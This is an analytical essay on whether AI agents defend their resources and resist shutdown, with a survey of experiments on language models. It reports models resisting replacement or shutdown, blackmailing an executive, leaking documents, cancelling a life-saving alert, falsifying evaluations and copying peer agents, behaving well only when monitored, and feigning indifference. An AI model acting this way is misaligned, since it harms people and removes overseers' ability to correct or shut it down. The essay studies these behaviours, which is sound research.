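Agents can compete even if their goals are unrelated. In experiments published in 2022, Harris and Suo extended Turner and colleagues' measure of power to small grids with two agents, one of which adapted to the other's behaviour. When the agents' goals were unrelated, positions that gave the adapting agent more power tended to leave the other with less. An agent may therefore gain from another's loss without caring about the other. But we can infer little from this measure, or from the original, about a particular agent with a modest goal. And if two agents can't affect each other, neither gains when the other is weakened.

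Some researchers expect competition to remove agents that don't defend or rebuild their resources. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will vary, that developers will copy the more successful ones, and that systems which look after their own interests will therefore spread. If he is right, agents that are indifferent to their resources may be common at first and rare later, even if nobody intends this.

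Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like breeding domestic animals than like evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to copy, and they may prefer obedient ones. For example, a company might keep a system that accepts shutdown and delete one that resists. They agree with Hendrycks that systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

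The reply seems right about systems whose owners can see how they behave and replace what they lose. A delivery company can buy new drones for a system that never defends them, so the system can survive without looking after itself. The argument from selection is stronger where agents have to obtain their own replacements. Even then, selection can favour individuals that don't protect themselves, such as worker bees.

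### Telling why an agent gave way

An agent that lets somebody take three of its machines may have no use for them, may be built to disregard the loss, or may be waiting for a better time to take them back. An observer can't tell which is true from the first loss alone, but one who knows the agent's goal can learn more from what happens next.

| Later observation | No use for the machines | Built to disregard losses | Waiting |
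|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody threatens a machine the goal needs, too late to replace it | Defends it | Doesn't defend it | Defends it |
| Taking back the lost machines becomes easy | Leaves them | May take them, if it still values gains | Takes them |
| A change in the task makes spare machines useful | Starts to defend them | Still doesn't defend them | Defends them if waiting no longer pays |
| The period before an opportunity arises | Makes no preparations | Makes no preparations | May scout or save supplies |

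The first two observations are enough in principle. If the agent doesn't defend a machine that it needs and has no time to replace, it is probably built to disregard the loss. If it does defend that machine, the observer can make the machines it lost earlier easy to recover. An agent that was waiting will take them back, while one with no use for them will leave them.

In practice, an agent may misjudge its situation, or the observer may be wrong about what the agent needs. Suppose the three explanations are equally likely at first. An agent with no use for the lost machines defends the one it needs 90% of the time, a waiting agent defends it 80% of the time, and an agent that disregards losses defends it 5% of the time. If the agent doesn't defend the machine, the probability that it disregards losses rises from 33% to 76%. The probability that it is waiting falls only to 16%, which may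 still be too high for an observer with much to lose.

A waiting agent may also pretend to be indifferent so that it can surprise its opponent. It would ignore the machines that the observer had made easy to recover, and hide its preparations. Similarly, Slantchev argues in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong side may pretend to be weak during negotiations so that it can surprise its opponent if war breaks out.

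But an agent has to give up resources to keep pretending, and an observer can increase how much it must give up. Suppose a successful surprise attack would gain the agent 30 points, and it thinks it has a 50% chance of success if nobody suspects it. The pretence is then worth up to 15 points. The agent will let a machine worth 10 points go to avoid suspicion, but it will defend one worth 20. An observer therefore learns something from a test only if the agent would lose more by pretending than it could expect to gain later. Small tests are enough for an agent that can't expect to gain much, but they reveal little about a highly capable one that might expect to win almost everything if it waits.

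## What tests of current AI systems show

An observer can investigate why an agent gave up its machines by threatening other machines it holds and seeing what it does. Researchers have run tests of this kind on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They tell a model that it is about to be shut down, or that it will lose another agent, energy in a simulated world or territory in a simulated war, and record its response.

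Many models resist, which could mean that they want to survive or only that they value their operation for the sake of a task. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing how the loss would affect the task. The predictions in this table follow from the definitions of final value, instrumental value and built-in disregard. They assume that resisting is easy and that the model believes what it reads about its successor.

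| Situation | Operation is only a means | Operation also has final value | Model disregards shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is unfinished and nobody will take it over | Resists | Resists | Accepts |
| The task is finished | Accepts | Resists | Accepts |
| A successor would do the task better | Accepts | May resist | Accepts |
| A successor would do the task worse | Resists | Resists | Accepts |

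Language models may also resist for a reason this table leaves out. They learn by predicting human writing, which *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) points out is full of reasoning about survival. A model that reads about a machine facing shutdown may continue the story as a human author would.

### Replacement by a better system

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another. The new system scored up to five percentage points higher on average across a few standard tests. Each model faced every decision twice, once as the old system and once as the new one. The researchers counted how often a model chose to keep the old system when it was the old system, but chose to install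 the new one when it was the new one.

| Model | Share of decisions that it reversed in its own favour |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% |

Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also reverse its decision against its own interest just as often, which the models almost never did. When the models were asked to decide as outsiders, their verdicts mostly agreed with those of the new system, so the inconsistency came mainly from old systems that wouldn't step aside. In six models tested further, the rate was still between 31% and 78% when the old system was a known security risk.

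A model that cared only about the company's results would accept being replaced by a better one. But loyalty to an assigned role could explain much of the resistance, just as a salesman praises whichever product he is selling. When Migliarini and colleagues told one model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, to put the company's interests above its own, its rate of resistance fell from 76.6% to 48.3%. When they told it to accept replacement, the rate fell to 32.1%. They think the remaining resistance shows an objective that competes with the instructions. It could equally show that the model follows instructions imperfectly, since all the model loses in the test is its role in a story.

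Models that reason at length before answering generally did better. The same instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate of Qwen3-30B's reasoning version from 33.2% to 3.2%. Telling that version it was in an evaluation also lowered its rate, to 19.7%, so its answers may partly have been tailored to what the testers seemed to want. Its baseline rate varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, so the effect of any one sentence is hard to measure.

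In a further test, which used the published scores of real models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival in at least half of the trials. One rival was GPT-5, which had scored 68.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with Claude's 83.4%. A model that valued its own operation as a means to its goals would normally refuse to hand its work to a worse successor. Claude seemed at first to have weighed the evidence fairly, but this result looks more like built-in disregard for its own operation. However, one lower score doesn't prove that GPT-5 would have done the job worse.

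### Replacement that threatens a goal

In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published tests in which models had more at stake. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. Each model had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and found evidence that he was having an affair. Anthropic reported results for five leading models, each from a different company, and their rates of blackmailing him ranged from 79% to 96% of runs.

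In a second scenario, the firm had adopted a strategy that conflicted with the model's goal, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. Nobody threatened the model. All 16 models leaked documents in some runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 4% of the time and GPT-4o 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so 99% or 100% of the time. In control runs without these pressures, the only misconduct was one leak by one model.

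The leaks show that a goal can be enough to produce serious misconduct, without any wish to survive. But a threat was also enough without a conflict over goals, since rates remained high when the model had no explicit goal and read that its successor would be more capable and share its aims. According to the table, a model that valued its operation only as a means would accept such a successor if it believed the assurance. In one run, Claude Opus 4 wrote that it couldn't verify the claim and added, "If the wipe proceeds, I lose all ability to advance my mandate." This is instrumental reasoning combined with distrust, though Salib cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action.

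In the most extreme scenario, the executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Claude may have been indifferent to being replaced, or it may have minded but cared more about the man's life. A further test could distinguish these explanations by giving it a harmless way to stay in operation, which an indifferent model would have no reason to use.

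Anthropic had deliberately left the models few choices. In some versions, for example, emails showed that other employees had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind. The models also behaved better when they suspected a test, so the rates don't measure how often they would do this at a real company.

Newer Claude models no longer behave this way in the test, with perfect scores since Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the Jerusalem Post. But a good score can be misleading. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented dilemmas, yet misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. Training can therefore produce something like built-in disregard in familiar situations without making it reliable elsewhere. The same doubt applies to Thornley's neutrality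 training.

Other kinds of misconduct have continued. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures, including models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Shutdown before the task is finished

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research, which ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models in 2025. A model worked through a series of maths problems until it received a warning that asking for the next one would shut it down. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 did this often, and sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

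Critics suspected that the instructions caused the resistance, because they asked the model both to solve all the problems and to accept a shutdown that made this impossible. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined this explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. They used a strict measure that counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as resistance. Each row of the table is based on 1,000 runs.

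| What the researchers told the model or changed | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| The model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini also complied every time the researchers added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

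How much the models resist depends heavily on the wording of their instructions. Palisade had tried clearer instructions of its own, which reduced resistance but didn't end it, and these also worked less well in Google DeepMind's environment. Even if a model never resists in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could be as high as about 0.3%. In its written reasoning, Gemini often suggested the situation might be a trick or a puzzle, so some of its resistance may have been an attempt to find the intended solution.

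Overall, the results match the first column of the table of predictions. Gemini often resisted shutdown when it would have left its task unfinished, and accepted shutdown once the task was done. This fits an agent that values its own operation only as a means of finishing its task.

The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. Others replied that instrumental convergence predicts that a system will resist shutdown in order to finish a task, even if, like Omohundro's chess robot, it has no wish to survive. They argued that the clarified instructions worked because the model gave following instructions an even higher priority than finishing the maths.

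Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to a model, and disobeying a vague instruction to allow shutdown is worth −4. Resisting shutdown is then worth 6 and complying 0, so the model resists. If disobeying a clear instruction is worth −20, resisting is worth −10 and the model complies. Shutdown still deprives it of the 10 points for finishing, so it isn't indifferent to shutdown. It complies because the clear instruction makes resisting worse for it.

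How much this matters for safety is still in dispute. One side sees an important difference between a model that takes its goal from each set of instructions and one that keeps a goal of surviving from task to task. On this view, if the first kind reliably obeys a rule that allowing shutdown takes priority over the task, designers can put that rule into every set of instructions. The other side answers that designers can't list every harmful action that might help with a task, and that a model could work out again in each task why it should keep running.

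The first side seems right that this experiment provides very little evidence of a wish to survive, but the other side is right that the danger Omohundro and Bostrom described never depended on such a wish. In practice, it matters whether clear instructions will still outweigh the task when tasks are longer and more valuable, and a few maths problems can't show that.

### Losing another agent

A model may also act to prevent the loss of another agent. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found this in all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, at rates of up to 99%. The models also protected themselves more when another agent was present, so testing a model alone may understate how strongly it resists shutdown.

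*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 replication, describes tests in which a model either evaluates another agent's work, knowing that a low score will lead to the agent's shutdown, or manages files on a server where the agent is stored. The model also sees a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which summarizes how well the two have worked together. Nobody asks it to protect the other agent. Some models still falsified the evaluation, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the agent to another server. Others, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes refused the task openly.

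The replication used five of the models, with at least 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. In most scenarios the models again gave more protection to agents that had cooperated well, but the size of the effect was less stable. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

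An agent has instrumental reasons to protect a useful ally, which could explain why good partners got more help. But Potter and colleagues found that models protected even agents they recognised as uncooperative, which usefulness doesn't explain well. The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as the AI, which counts against a special loyalty among AI systems.

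The models may instead have learned from human writing that it is wrong to get a colleague fired or destroyed. If so, they value the colleague's survival partly for its own sake, and none of the three kinds of indifference describes their attitude to this loss. Researchers could test this more clearly by telling the model that it will never work with the colleague again. If the model was only protecting a useful partner, their past cooperation should then no longer affect its behavior.

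More capable models don't consistently protect others more or less. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally did so less. More reasoning before acting increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In OLMo-3-7B, a small model, the total rate of protecting others hardly changed over three stages of training, at 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%. But the rate of copying the other agent to safety fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only when monitored rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Someone who tested only for copying would have thought the training had largely worked.

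In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* mentions that the agents set up an unauthorised message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked. Agents that share such an aim have a reason to cooperate even if none of them minds losing the others.

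### Running out of energy

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) simulated a world in which five small language models lost energy with every piece of text they produced and earned it by solving problems. A model that ran out stopped until another one donated energy to it. The researchers instructed every model to stay active and to maximise either its own energy or the group's total. They ran each version five times, for up to 30 rounds.

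| Measure | Goal: own energy | Goal: group's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Donations as a share of Gemma4-E4B's actions | 0% | 29% |
| Runs in which Gemma4-E4B ran out of energy | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Average rounds in which Qwen3-8B was active | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Average rounds in which Qwen3.5-9B was active | 5.2 | 10.4 |

With the group goal, Gemma gave energy to the two larger models and sometimes ran out as a result. These donations usually reduced the group's total, because Qwen3-8B regained an average of only 0.45 units of energy for each unit it used, and Qwen3.5-9B only 0.36. Gemma's behavior looks like that of an agent that places no final value on its own resources and uses them for a shared goal, but an agent that calculated well would have let the larger models stop. In another version, where larger models no longer used more energy for the same amount of text, no model ran out and none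 donated anything. The donations apparently served to revive inactive partners, whether or not this helped the total.

The models learned from their losses. When they could remember earlier rounds, hard problems made up 38.1% of their attempts under the own-energy goal. Without memory, the share rose to 56.6% because they kept choosing problems they were likely to fail. The models rarely harmed each other. When they could ruin a problem for the others by giving up a little energy, only one model did so, four times in all.

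Hansen and colleagues told the models to stay active, so their results can't show whether the models would try to survive without that instruction. Masumori and Ikegami left it out of their August 2025 study, in which eight models moved around a grid looking for energy. The instructions described the rules without setting a goal. In one test, two agents stood next to each other with very little energy and no way of finding more. Each could share energy with the other, or kill it and take its energy.

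GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

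Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its earlier attacks may have reflected a real survival instinct. It seems at least as likely that the model was acting out whichever story the prompt suggested. All the percentages are also multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials for each model and prompt. GPT-4o would then have attacked five times without the extra sentence and once with it.

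In a second test, the models were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed poison. They may have refused in order to survive, or because they expected to fail. The instructions warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would die "soon", and a model that expected to die before it reached the treasure had no reason to go, even if the treasure was all it cared about.

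GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the poison every time. They may have valued their survival only as a means and judged the treasure worth the risk, or they may have disregarded the danger. A version with two treasures could distinguish these explanations. If dying while fetching the first treasure meant losing the chance to fetch a more valuable second one, a model that valued survival as a means would avoid the poison until it had the second treasure.

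### Losing a war

Simulated wars show what models do when they are losing to an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

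No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation escalated the lesser nuclear actions it had chosen.

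In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. When there was a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. No scenario was played both with and without a deadline, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But the change is what we would expect of an agent with a goal, because when it is about to lose everything and has no time to recover, even a desperate gamble can't leave it much worse off.

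Some of the models' written reasoning suggests that losing their armies and cities mattered to them. In one game, Claude explained a large escalation by citing its "catastrophic" territorial and military position and the fear that accepting the loss would lead to others elsewhere. It treated territory and reputation as means to keep its country powerful. An agent could reason this way without valuing them for their own sake, but not if it had no use for them or disregarded their loss.

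The design may also have made concessions unattractive. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a player gained little by settling for a modest share. And since nobody really died, a model could play a ruthless leader without doing any harm. The design may not be the whole explanation, though. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

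When threatened, the models escalated in return more often than they complied, which is further evidence against indifference. An agent that didn't mind the threatened loss would have had no reason to change its plans because of the threat.
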